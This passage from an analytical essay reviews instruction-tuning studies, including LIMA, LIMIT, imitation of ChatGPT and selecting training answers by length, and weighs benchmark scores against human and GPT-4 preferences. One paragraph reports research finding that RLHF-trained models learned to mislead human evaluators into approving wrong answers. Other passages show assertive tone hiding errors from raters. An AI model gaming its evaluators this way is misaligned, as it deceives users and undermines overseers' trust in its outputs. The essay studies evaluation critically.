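Matched data worked much better on factual questions. The researchers gave ChatGPT a few sample questions and answers at a time and had it write 6,000 more in the same style. Fine-tuning on these raised the 13B model from 20 to 27, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. The researchers conclude that copying one specific behaviour is far more feasible than copying everything ChatGPT can do.

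The 6,000 examples, however, probably taught the model to reply with only a name or a date, as exact matching requires, more than they taught it facts. Their questions were new, and few of their answers can also have been answers to test questions. Format may also explain the drop after broad imitation, because a model trained on long conversations is more likely to add words that stop its answer from matching. Gudibande and colleagues blame a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Exact-match scores can depend on style too, though a different style from the one people like, so the fall from 20 to 15 doesn't have to mean that the model forgot a quarter of what it knew.

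Not all studies find that imitation leaves benchmark scores flat. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on a large set of shared ChatGPT conversations, its MMLU score rose by almost 12 points. Their training recipe differed from that of the study that found flat scores, as did their data to some extent, and neither study shows which difference mattered.

### Easy to copy, hard to check

Gudibande and colleagues argue that human ratings and benchmark scores conflict because they measure different things. They compared the form of their 13B models' answers with the form of ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. The last column below compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

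| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By 20 million tokens, the imitation models had fully matched the tone and made good progress on most of the other features. The crowd workers' ratings also levelled off early, as one would expect if the workers were responding to these features.

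In one example, a user asks how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. ChatGPT and the imitation model both give an overview, a numbered list and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the imitation model's is wrong throughout. Its errors include the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when adding a critic is the point of actor-critic methods. A rater can see the structure in seconds, but would have to know the subject or look it up to notice the mistake.

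This account is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly, because nobody checked the 255 pairs for errors that the raters had missed. The raters also saw different kinds of requests from those in the benchmarks. When the researchers sorted 50 ShareGPT queries by type, 31% asked the model to write something and only 16% were general questions. On a request for a birthday poem, the imitation model may have been as good as ChatGPT. Showing that people overrated the answers would require counting the errors in the same answers they judged.

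### Counting the errors that people miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how much different kinds of error lower human ratings. In its first experiment, one group of crowd workers checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. Refusals to answer lowered ratings the most, and factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered them much less.

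The second experiment changed the tone of the answers. Hidden instructions told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or else in a cautious and uncertain way, and other versions varied how complex the language was. Crowd workers again looked for errors, in 1,500 new answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them as a reference. Refusals don't count in these figures:

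| Tone | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

When answers had an ordinary tone, crowd workers reported factual errors in about a fifth as many as the researchers did. The proportion was about a tenth for assertive answers and more than half for cautious ones. The instructions told workers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They were paid £0.60 per pair of answers and earned a median of over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes on two answers and a list of possible errors.

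The evidence that people miss errors is stronger than the evidence on tone. If the researchers divided their 300 answers evenly among the five versions, each percentage comes from about 60 answers or fewer. The gap between crowd workers and researchers was 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, but with samples of that size the margin of error would be about 15 points. The 6-point difference between assertive and ordinary answers could easily be chance. The researchers were also checking for an effect they expected to find, and they concede that they weren't strictly unbiased.

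People also rated assertive answers higher. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues point out that better answers may sound more assertive.

### Newer tests of confident wording

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested tone with more people and tighter control. Each of 800 Mechanical Turk workers read one explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short text. The researchers had planted an error in most of the explanations, and they varied the tone by changing only words such as "might" or "definitely". Workers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their trust in the model hardly changed with the tone.

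The effect is statistically significant but much smaller than the contrast in Hosking and colleagues' data. The percentages seem to include explanations without a planted error, since they average 46%, while workers reported errors in 58% of the explanations that had one. Confident wording may therefore make people less willing to report errors in general, as well as less able to spot real ones. Moral judgments have no answer key, so the result may not carry over to questions of fact.

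Hedging doesn't always help people spot a model's mistakes. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people an AI partner's moves in a puzzle. With the partner's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the partner described each piece precisely and the researchers added hedges only to wrong moves, people accepted 36%. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty didn't help, because that uncertainty predicted its mistakes poorly. A chatbot that sounds cautious about everything would presumably not make its raters more accurate either.

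Results also depend on who is judging. On Search Arena, where people vote on answers from models that search the web, irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of winning almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 (*Search Arena*, 2025). By contrast, *SciArena* (2025) reports that users of a similar platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that supported the claim. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' advice to use domain experts and harder prompts, though people also ask different kinds of questions on the two platforms.

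### What carries over to LIMA

The LIMA comparison had the same weaknesses, including its reliance on crowd workers and its headline figures that counted ties along with wins. If Hosking and colleagues' workers missed most factual errors while looking for them, LIMA's raters, who weren't told to check facts, probably missed many too.

The training data differed more. LIMA was fine-tuned on 1,000 mostly human-written examples, not tens of thousands of answers from a competing assistant, so it can't have won votes by copying the assistant it was compared with. But its Stack Exchange and wikiHow examples could have taught it an orderly, confident style just as well. Gudibande and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on answers containing facts the model never learned may train it to guess. An expert's Stack Exchange answer can do that as easily as one from ChatGPT. LIMA's 65B base model had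 probably learned more facts than a 13B one, though, and so had to guess less often.

LIMA's true win rates aren't necessarily lower, because raters who miss errors can also overrate its RLHF-trained rivals, perhaps by more. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge within a few minutes whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. LIMA might therefore have done better or worse against DaVinci003 if raters had counted errors properly, and the votes don't show which model was more accurate.

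The two groups of researchers agree on the role of pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues regard it as the main source of a model's capabilities and fine-tuning as a light way to draw out what the model already knows, which is very nearly the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Their tests of knowledge and skill before and after fine-tuning are better evidence for this view than the LIMA win rates. Their evidence on model size is rougher, because the smallest of their three models, GPT-2, differs from LLaMA in its pretraining data as well as its size.

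Imitation has had better results since 2023. The revised paper already dropped the phrase "false promise" from its abstract's conclusion and acknowledged that imitation is useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) cites DeepSeek's smaller models as a well-known success. The Chinese company trained them on output from its reasoning model R1, and some beat R1 on certain reasoning tasks. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026) describes fine-tuning on a closed model's text as a common and effective way to improve a smaller model. *Imprinting* (2026) still cites Gudibande and colleagues to show that copying a model's outputs doesn't necessarily recover its abilities, but notes that training on its written-out reasoning does transfer some of them. The ShareGPT conversations that Gudibande and colleagues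 collected contained mostly ChatGPT's finished answers and much less of the reasoning behind them.

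## LIMIT and its two opposite rankings

Gudibande and colleagues used training data copied from ChatGPT. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran a similar pair of tests with LIMA's 1,000 examples. They fine-tuned one copy of a pretrained model on LIMA and another on a set more than 50 times as large, so differences in pretraining can't explain the results. GPT-4 preferred the LIMA copy's answers, but the other copy scored higher on capability benchmarks.

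### One pretrained model, several training sets

The AI company MosaicML had pretrained the two models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on about a trillion tokens each and assembled a fine-tuning set for each, partly to raise benchmark scores. Instruct-v1, for the 7B model, has 59,300 examples, most of them from crowd workers' conversations with Anthropic's models. Instruct-v3, for the 30B model, has 56,200 examples and combines part of Instruct-v1 with math problems, database queries, and long passages with questions about them. Answers in both sets tend to be shorter than a paragraph.

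Jha and colleagues also drew random subsets of 5,000 examples for the 7B model and 1,000 for the 30B model, and made a mixture by adding LIMA's examples to each subset. They used SFT for all the training.

The first test was MosaicML's Eval Gauntlet, a suite of 34 benchmarks, including MMLU, in five categories. The suite rescales each accuracy so that guessing earns zero:

score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

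An accuracy of 30% on questions with four options becomes 0.05/0.75, or 6.7 points out of 100. The overall score is the average of the five category scores. On multiple-choice questions, the model writes nothing and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so an attractive style does not raise its score on them.

For the second test, GPT-4 judged answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts through AlpacaEval's pipeline. Each model answered every prompt three times. GPT-4 had to rank one answer first, but it rated the two equal on one to five prompts per comparison, and the researchers excluded those prompts from the win rates.

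### The results side by side

The win rates below are against the LIMA model of the same size.

| Training data | 7B: benchmarks | 7B: win rate | 30B: benchmarks | 30B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | – | 42.9 | – |
| LIMA | 34.1 | – | 43.9 | – |
| Instruct subset | 35.6 | 40.9% | 46.6 | 20.5% |
| Full Instruct set | 36.0 | 45.3% | 46.1 | 39.3% |
| Subset plus LIMA | 34.9 | 65.1% | 45.2 | 46.7% |

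GPT-4 preferred the 30B LIMA model to the full-Instruct model 60.7% of the time and to the subset model 79.5% of the time. The four fine-tuned 30B models rank in exactly opposite orders on the two tests. This pattern does not hold at 7B, where the mixture beat LIMA on both tests.

But the benchmark differences are much smaller. Fine-tuning added at most 3.7 points to either model's average, while the untuned 30B model scored 9.6 points higher than the untuned 7B model. This fits Zhou and colleagues' view that ability comes mostly from pretraining.

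### Where the benchmark gap comes from

The category scores of the 30B models show that the Instruct advantage is quite narrow.

| Category | No tuning | LIMA | Instruct subset | Full Instruct set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 49.1 | 51.0 | 49.4 | 48.7 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 46.4 | 49.9 | 49.8 | 47.4 |
| Language understanding | 47.4 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 50.5 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 23.1 | 24.6 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
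| Reading comprehension | 48.4 | 45.6 | 58.2 | 60.2 |

The LIMA model beat the full-Instruct model in three of the five categories and would have led by 0.9 points on average without reading comprehension. At 7B, the full-Instruct model led in four categories, but reading comprehension still accounted for about two-thirds of its overall lead.

Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. One of the six commonsense benchmarks has only 32 questions, and five more correct answers on it would close the 2.5-point gap in that category. The 14.6-point gap in reading comprehension is far too large to explain this way.

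Instruct-v3 prepares a model unusually well for the reading tests. Four of its sources, which consist of long texts with questions or summaries, supply 19% of the examples and 75% of the tokens. Fine-tuning on a random subset of 1,000 examples, which would include about 190 from these sources, raised the reading score by almost ten points. It seems unlikely that the model learned to understand texts from so few examples.

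*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes the general problem that a model may score higher because it has had more exposure to the test task, not because it is better. One remedy is to train every model on the task before testing it. Training on the LIMA-Instruct mixture is a rough version of this, and raised the LIMA model's reading score from 45.6 to 51.2.

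Familiarity with the format can't be the whole explanation, though. BoolQ, one of the reading tests, consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and its prompts already included ten worked examples. The untuned 30B model answered 75.7% correctly, the LIMA model 75.3% and the subset model 85.2%. Ten examples should be enough to show a model that the answer is yes or no, so the Instruct data probably also gave the subset model practice at finding answers in a passage.

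A training set has to match the test's task, not just its subject or wording, to help this much. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten pretrained models on each of ten datasets, using 1,000 examples per dataset. Mathematics data helped on mathematics tests. Data from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered most scores but not the score on Natural Questions, one of FLAN's sources. Yet the overall similarity in meaning between a training set and a test correlated only weakly with the gain (0.11, not statistically significant).

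### Why GPT-4 preferred the LIMA models

Jha and colleagues read some of the answers and found that the LIMA models tended to write more and use bullet points. Zhou and colleagues had chosen varied prompts but answers in a uniform style, which would teach a model to use that style for almost any request.

In one published example, the longer answer seems worse. Asked how a non-academic can tell whether scholars accept a book, the 7B LIMA model wrote three repetitive bullet points, one of which implies that academic journals publish books. The full-Instruct model needed only a few sentences to suggest checking citations, university syllabi and journal reviews. Another prompt asks the model to play a climber describing the summit of Everest. The 30B LIMA model did so, while the subset model warned the reader about the cold and offered congratulations. Jha and colleagues don't report GPT-4's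 verdicts on these answers, but the second example shows that LIMA's training could also produce better answers.

LIMA's training and test prompts are similar, which might have given its models an advantage. LIMIT therefore repeated the comparison on 300 prompts from the Instruct-v3 test set. GPT-4 still preferred the 30B LIMA model to the subset model, the full-Instruct model and the model trained on the mixture. At 7B, it preferred the LIMA model to the subset model, but it preferred the model trained on the mixture to the LIMA model.

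The 30B mixture's win rate against LIMA was surprisingly lower on the Instruct prompts (33.1%) than on LIMA's prompts (46.7%), although the mixture had trained on examples from Instruct-v3 and the LIMA model had not. If GPT-4 mainly rewarded familiarity with the type of prompt, the mixture should have done better on the Instruct prompts. It may have learned to answer them briefly, as its training examples do, while the LIMA model continued to write at length. In that case, GPT-4's preference for LIMA's style would have mattered more in this test than familiarity with the prompts.

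A larger experiment on a fixed base model points the same way. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on 12 datasets, one at a time, and tested each version on MMLU and on AlpacaEval against DaVinci003. Three of the results were:

| Training data | Average answer, in tokens | MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 31 | 50.6 | 3.2% |
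| Open Assistant | 213 | 43.3 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 70.5% |

Across all 12 datasets, the win rate has a correlation of 0.91 with the average length of the training answers and only 0.21 with the MMLU score. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4's preferences closely followed the number of different tokens in a model's answers. The model trained on ShareGPT did well on both tests, so the two don't have to conflict. The model trained on Flan V2 learned to give very short answers, which didn't hurt its multiple-choice score but brought its AlpacaEval win rate close to zero.

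### Size and content

The 30B LIMA and subset models provide the cleanest comparison in *LIMIT*. Both trained on 1,000 examples with the same settings, and both checkpoints came from the sixth epoch, so the main difference was the content of the examples. The subset model scored 2.7 points higher on the benchmarks, while LIMA had a 79.5% win rate. However, the LIMA model learned from more text, because the models learned only from the answer tokens and LIMA's answers are much longer.

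Jha and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the composition of the data, not its size. Their benchmark averages support this conclusion, with models trained on the small subsets scoring within half a point of those trained on the full sets. The individual results support it less consistently. On MMLU, the 30B subset model answered 48.1% correctly and the full-Instruct model 50.2%, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance with about 14,000 questions.

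GPT-4's judgments fit the conclusion less well. Against the same 30B LIMA model, the full-Instruct model won 39.3% of the time and the subset model 20.5%. Both sets have the same mix of sources, so more data, or the longer training that came with it, led GPT-4 to choose the model's answers more often. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports nearly the reverse. Style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, while accuracy on tasks such as mathematics kept rising. The researchers trained those models for the same task they tested, whereas the Instruct sets cover many tasks.

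The mixtures are a useful compromise, though Jha and colleagues' phrase "best of both worlds" slightly overstates the result. On the benchmarks, each mixture scored almost exactly halfway between the LIMA and subset models. The mixtures' advantage was in GPT-4's comparisons, where they did far better than the Instruct models.

The 7B mixture model's 65.1% win rate over the LIMA model may not be due to the mixing. The researchers trained every model for ten epochs and picked the checkpoint with the best benchmark results. For both of these models, that checkpoint came after the fourth epoch, when the mixture model had processed 24,000 examples, counting repeats, and the LIMA model 4,000. The learning rate rose to its peak over the first 2,400 examples, so the LIMA checkpoint had spent more than half of its training below the peak rate. A later LIMA checkpoint might have won more of the comparisons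 GPT-4 judged.

### Sampling error and single training runs

The sampling error is harder to calculate because each prompt has three answers, and GPT-4's verdicts on them may not be independent. For two evenly matched models, the 95% margin of error is between 3.3 points, if all 900 verdicts are independent, and 5.7 points, if the three verdicts on each prompt always agree and so effectively count as 300.

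Four of the six win rates in the table differ from 50% by more than the wider margin. They are LIMA's wins over the 7B subset model and both 30B Instruct models, and its loss to the 7B mixture. The full-Instruct 7B model's 45.3% is borderline. With the split between prompts and answers in Miller's example, the margin would be about 4.2 points, and LIMA's lead would be just significant. The 30B mixture's 46.7% is best regarded as a tie.

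These margins account for the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers, but not for variation between training runs. Jha and colleagues trained each model once because repeating the runs would have taken too much compute. As a partial check, they swapped the two Instruct sets between the model sizes, and GPT-4 again preferred LIMA. But all the comparisons at a given size used the same LIMA model, so if that model's training run turned out well by chance, every result at that size would shift in LIMA's favor.

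Training settings can matter more than the data. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA and on 1,000 long Alpaca answers, using 16 combinations of learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of epochs. With GPT-4o as judge, LIMA looked like the better dataset under some combinations and the worse one under others. When two models were both trained on LIMA with different settings, one beat the other on 146 of 180 prompts and lost on 27, a wider gap than any in *LIMIT*. The settings in that pair were very different, so repeating a run with the same settings would probably change the results much less.

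Jha and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset at a given model size, but those settings may have suited some datasets better than others. They also chose checkpoints by their scores on the same benchmarks they reported, which probably made all the benchmark scores slightly too high. This choice may have put the LIMA models at a disadvantage in the comparisons GPT-4 judged, since Zhou and colleagues had picked their checkpoint by the quality of its answers.

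The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 had to pick a winner even when two answers were equally good, and that they did not compare the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 60.7% would remain if the answers were equally long.

*LIMIT* also never used GPT-4 to compare the LIMA models with an RLHF-trained one, so GPT-4's preferences there show only which SFT data produced the answers it favored. The benchmark suite did include Meta's Llama 2 models, in both their pretrained versions and their chat versions, which were trained with SFT and then RLHF. The chat model scored 42.1 against the pretrained model's 40.0 at 7B, 47.5 against 47.9 at 13B, and 57.3 against 60.0 at 70B. Preference training didn't consistently raise the capability scores either, though these figures can't separate its effect from that of the SFT before it.

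## A thousand long answers against Llama-2-Chat

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) came closer than the LIMA study to a fair comparison with RLHF. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples and compared its AlpacaEval 2.0 score with that of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta built from the same pretrained model using about 27,000 SFT examples and 3 million preference pairs. Their best model scored 7.88%, compared with 4.96% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Stronger pretraining can't explain that gap, but the answers in the small training set came from OpenAI models that had been trained with RLHF.

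### Choosing examples by length

Zhao and colleagues selected the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca's 52,000, without checking their quality. An earlier project, AlpaGasus, had used GPT-3.5-Turbo to grade the Alpaca examples from 1 to 5 and kept those graded 4.5 or higher. Most of the 1,000 longest had received a 3.5.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on the longest examples, on LIMA's 1,000 examples, on the 1,000 highest-graded Alpaca examples (AlpaGasus-1k) and on all of Alpaca. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 compared the models' answers to 1,030 prompts from five test sets. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The figures below are percentages, and wins are those of the model trained on the longest answers.

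| Rival's training data | GPT-4: win | GPT-4: tie | GPT-4: loss | PaLM 2: win | PaLM 2: tie | PaLM 2: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 46.3 | 25.4 | 28.3 | 47.0 | 26.9 | 26.1 |
| AlpaGasus-1k | 67.7 | 16.5 | 15.8 | 71.9 | 20.8 | 7.3 |
| Alpaca, all 52,000 | 72.4 | 12.4 | 15.2 | 78.1 | 15.2 | 6.7 |

The 18-point lead over LIMA with GPT-4 as judge is clearly significant, given a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. The model also won on LIMA's own 300 test prompts, by 46% to 26%. With Llama-2-13B as the pretrained model, however, training on the longest answers won 36.2% of GPT-4's comparisons against LIMA's data and lost 44.3%, and it also lost with PaLM 2 as judge. Selecting by length is therefore not reliably better than Zhou and colleagues' selection by hand. But it did about as well while ignoring quality, which makes it doubtful that careful curation was the main reason for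 LIMA's success.

The benefit of choosing long answers depended on the source dataset. With PaLM 2 as the judge, a model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples beat one trained on a random 1,000 by 72.1% to 9.9%. The margin was 84.3% to 5.3% for OpenHermes, a larger collection, but only 39.7% to 31.2% for Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 examples with answers by ChatGPT. Evol-Instruct answers average 265 tokens, compared with 51 for Alpaca, so a model trained on a random sample of them already learns to write at some length.

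### Having GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the answers

Zhao and colleagues next had GPT-3.5-Turbo improve the 1,000 answers. They prompted it to be a "picky" assistant and explain why each answer was not good, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and structure. It then had to write a better answer with the same content, and they suggested changes such as adding bullet points. The average answer length fell slightly, from 257 tokens to 244.

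GPT-4 preferred the 7B model trained on the rewritten answers to the LIMA model by 61.0% to 19.7%, and the 13B version by 58.8% to 21.6%.

Part of this improvement may come from an overlap between the judging prompt and the rewriting prompt. In these comparisons, the judging prompt asked for ratings of helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, the first four items on the rewriting prompt's list, in the same order. GPT-3.5-Turbo had in effect rewritten the training answers to meet the judge's criteria. The criteria are sensible, so a model that learned to meet them may well be more useful, but the people who wrote LIMA's answers never saw them. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a different judging prompt, so this objection applies less to its results.

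### Eight wins in 805

The comparison with Llama-2-Chat uses AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. Zhao and colleagues copied Llama-2-Chat's score from the public leaderboard and ran their own models on the benchmark. They trained one version with NEFTune, which adds random noise to the training text's embeddings. The table also includes Tulu 2, another model based on Llama-2-7B, which was trained with SFT on 326,000 examples and then DPO on 64,000 preference pairs.

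| Version of Llama-2-7B | Win rate | Average length, characters | Lead over Llama-2-Chat, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 2.74% | 1,360 | −2.2 ± 1.9 |
| 1,000 longest | 3.16% | 1,810 | −1.8 ± 1.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.96% | 1,479 | – |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten | 6.00% | 1,732 | +1.0 ± 2.2 |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten, with noise | 7.88% | 1,801 | +2.9 ± 2.4 |
| Tulu 2 with DPO | 8.20% | 1,663 | +3.2 ± 2.4 |

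The margins in the last column are calculated as if every prompt were a plain win or loss and the two win rates were independent. The true margins are probably somewhat smaller, because AlpacaEval 2.0 counts fractions of a win and both models answered the same prompts, some of which were probably easier for both.

The 6.00% win rate that Zhao and colleagues say surpasses Llama-2-Chat amounts to about 48 wins, against 40 for Llama-2-Chat. This difference is not significant, and the margin of error would have to be about half as wide for it to be. The version trained with noise leads significantly, by about 23 wins. But it was the best of several versions, and noise added only 0.2 points for Mistral-7B and 0.3 for Llama-2-13B, so some of the 1.9 points it added here may be luck.

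These results still support a modest version of the claim. On this benchmark, the best small-data model was at least roughly as good as Llama-2-Chat and nearly as good as Tulu 2. But none of the win rates is corrected for length, and the rewritten-answer models wrote 17% to 22% more than Llama-2-Chat on average.

### What a few per cent against GPT-4 Turbo can show

Both models lose to GPT-4 Turbo on more than 90% of prompts. Their ranking therefore depends mainly on the few prompts where a weak model can beat a strong one, perhaps because the request is easy or GPT-4 Turbo's answer has a flaw.

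Zhao and colleagues' own results show how much such a test can miss. The LIMA model and the model trained on all of Alpaca have the same AlpacaEval 2.0 score, 2.74%. But when GPT-4 compared each with the model trained on the longest answers, the LIMA model won on 28.3% of the prompts and the Alpaca model on only 15.2%. The two tests used different prompts, judge instructions and versions of the judge, but a gap that large should affect any measure of overall quality at least slightly.

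A direct comparison between the rewritten-answer model and Llama-2-Chat would have been far more informative, because all 1,030 prompts would have provided evidence about which was better. Zhao and colleagues already had the prompts and the judges, and Meta had released Llama-2-Chat for anyone to download.

The first version of AlpacaEval, with its weaker baseline, left more room to tell such models apart. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat won 87.3% of comparisons there, compared with 62.70% for LIMA at 65B. Different groups ran the two evaluations, possibly with different settings, but a 25-point deficit is large for a model nine times the size. Llama-2 had newer pretraining than the LLaMA model behind LIMA, so RLHF can't account for the whole gap.

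### A different verdict on MT-Bench

Zhao and colleagues also call their MT-Bench results competitive. But the only models in their table are ones they fine-tuned themselves on the small datasets or on Alpaca, so it contains no RLHF-trained rival. Here are the LIMA models and the models trained on rewritten answers with noise, on both benchmarks:

| Pretrained model | AlpacaEval 2.0: LIMA | AlpacaEval 2.0: rewritten | MT-Bench: LIMA | MT-Bench: rewritten |
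|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.74% | 7.88% | 3.95 | 4.28 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.64% | 8.76% | 5.18 | 5.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.76% | 11.94% | 6.18 | 6.18 |

With Mistral-7B, rewriting nearly doubled the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 but did not change the MT-Bench score. With Llama-2-7B, the win rate almost tripled, while the MT-Bench score rose by a third of a point out of ten. That rise could easily be due to chance. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind MT-Bench, found that the benchmark could separate only 22.6% of pairs among 20 leading models with 95% confidence.

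The 7B scores on MT-Bench are also low for the period. Hugging Face's *leaderboard table 20230802* (2023) lists 6.86 for Llama-2-Chat 70B, but that model is ten times larger. Vicuna-7B is a fairer comparison. It had no preference training but was trained on a large set of shared ChatGPT conversations. It scored 4.16% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 6.00% and 7.88% for the models trained on rewritten answers. The order reverses on MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues' 7B model trained on such conversations averaged 6.00, against 4.18 and 4.28 for those two models, even though Vicuna started from the older LLaMA.

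The follow-up questions in MT-Bench probably explain much of this. Alpaca's examples are single exchanges, while many of the shared conversations have several turns. AlpacaEval has only single requests, so it doesn't measure how well a model holds a conversation, which Llama-2-Chat was trained to do.

Neither benchmark measures safety, another aim of Meta's training. Zhao and colleagues say they did not explore safety. On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model produces toxic text, *Camels in a Changing Climate* reports a rate of 0.0% for Llama-2-Chat at all three sizes.

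### Whether length explains the wins

A model trained on the longest answers available might win only because judges like long answers. Zhao and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence against this and call it conclusive, but none of that evidence compares their models with Llama-2-Chat.

| Evidence | Rivals covered |
|---|---|
| Similar average length | LIMA |
| Comparisons at matched length | Alpaca, AlpaGasus-1k |
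| Higher limit on answer length | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Change in length during training | GPT-4 Turbo |
| 425 human preferences | Alpaca |
| Knowledge benchmarks | Alpaca, AlpaGasus-1k, LIMA |

There is fairly good evidence that answer length does not explain the win over LIMA. With Llama-2-7B, the model trained on the longest answers averaged 225 tokens and the LIMA model 212. With Mistral-7B, the model trained on the longest answers averaged 184 tokens to the LIMA model's 208, and still won by 44.2% to 33.9%. A general preference for longer answers should have favoured LIMA there, although averages can hide differences on individual prompts.

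For the other two rivals, Zhao and colleagues brought the answer lengths closer together. With Llama-2-7B, they blocked the end-of-answer token until the model had written 150 tokens. With Mistral-7B, they used the prompts to ask the rivals for a certain number of paragraphs and, in the AlpaGasus comparison, to ask their own model to use as few words as possible. The leads below are wins minus losses with GPT-4 as judge, and the lengths are averages after matching.

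| Rival and method | Length, own model and rival | Original lead | Lead after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, delayed ending | 202 and 199 tokens | 57 points | 49 points |
| AlpaGasus-1k, delayed ending | 202 and 153 tokens | 52 points | 34 points |
| Alpaca, changed prompts | 184 and 197 tokens | 69 points | 33 points |
| AlpaGasus-1k, changed prompts | 158 and 143 tokens | 53 points | 13 points |

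Delaying the ending is a poor test because the Alpaca model normally stops much sooner, and forcing it to continue probably produces filler. Changing the prompts is fairer because the model can plan a longer answer. With that method, the lead over Alpaca halved and the lead over AlpaGasus-1k shrank by three-quarters. Both leads remained significant, so length doesn't fully explain the original wins, but it seems to account for a large part of them. The judge may still have been right to prefer the longer answers, since some of the extra text was presumably useful.

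The test with a higher token limit is only weak evidence against a length bias in the judge. Raising the limit from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 increased the average answer of the best 7B model from 1,801 characters to 2,478, while its win rate fell from 7.88% to 7.83%. This change affects only answers that reach the lower limit. At about four characters per token, such an answer could grow by at most 8,200 characters, so an average increase of 677 means that at least 8% of the answers were reaching the limit. AlpacaEval's mostly simple prompts rarely need 8,000 characters, and many of these answers had probably become repetitive. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the 7B LIMA model repeatedly lists the same restaurant in a Swiss travel itinerary. Doubling the length of such an answer would probably not help it win, even with a judge that favors long answers.

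The same arithmetic supports Zhao and colleagues on another point. If 8% of the answers were that long, the others averaged only about 1,200 characters, less than Llama-2-Chat's overall average. The model's answers may therefore be longer on average than Llama-2-Chat's only because a small number of them failed.

Runaway answers may also explain why length fell as the win rate rose during most of training, since a model learning when to stop would show both trends. The result shows that longer answers are not always better, but because it compares versions of one model, it can't show how much length helped against a different model.

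The human study is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on a language model's judgments. People compared the answers that the longest-answer model and the model trained on all of Alpaca gave to 100 prompts, and were told not to vote for an answer because of its length. The longest-answer model won 71.0% of the 425 preferences. Even if all the votes on a prompt counted as only one, the margin of error would be about 9 points, so people clearly preferred it. However, the Alpaca model was the weakest rival, and its answers were less than half as long, so people may still have favored the longer answers for their extra detail.

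On four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the pretrained Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1%, the LIMA model 55.9% and the model trained on rewritten answers 56.4%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can improve factuality. About four-fifths of the last model's 3.3-point gain over the pretrained model comes from TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 39.0% to 49.6%. The MMLU score rose only from 46.6% to 46.8%. Learning to avoid popular misconceptions, which TruthfulQA tests, is useful, but the results are little evidence that the model gained knowledge.

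Zhao and colleagues' comments on their own examples show how easily readers can miss mistakes in a fluent answer. They describe a Swiss itinerary from the model trained on the longest answers as accurate apart from a cheese that doesn't exist. But the itinerary also recommends the James Bond Museum in Meiringen, where the museum is about Sherlock Holmes.

### The teacher behind the answers

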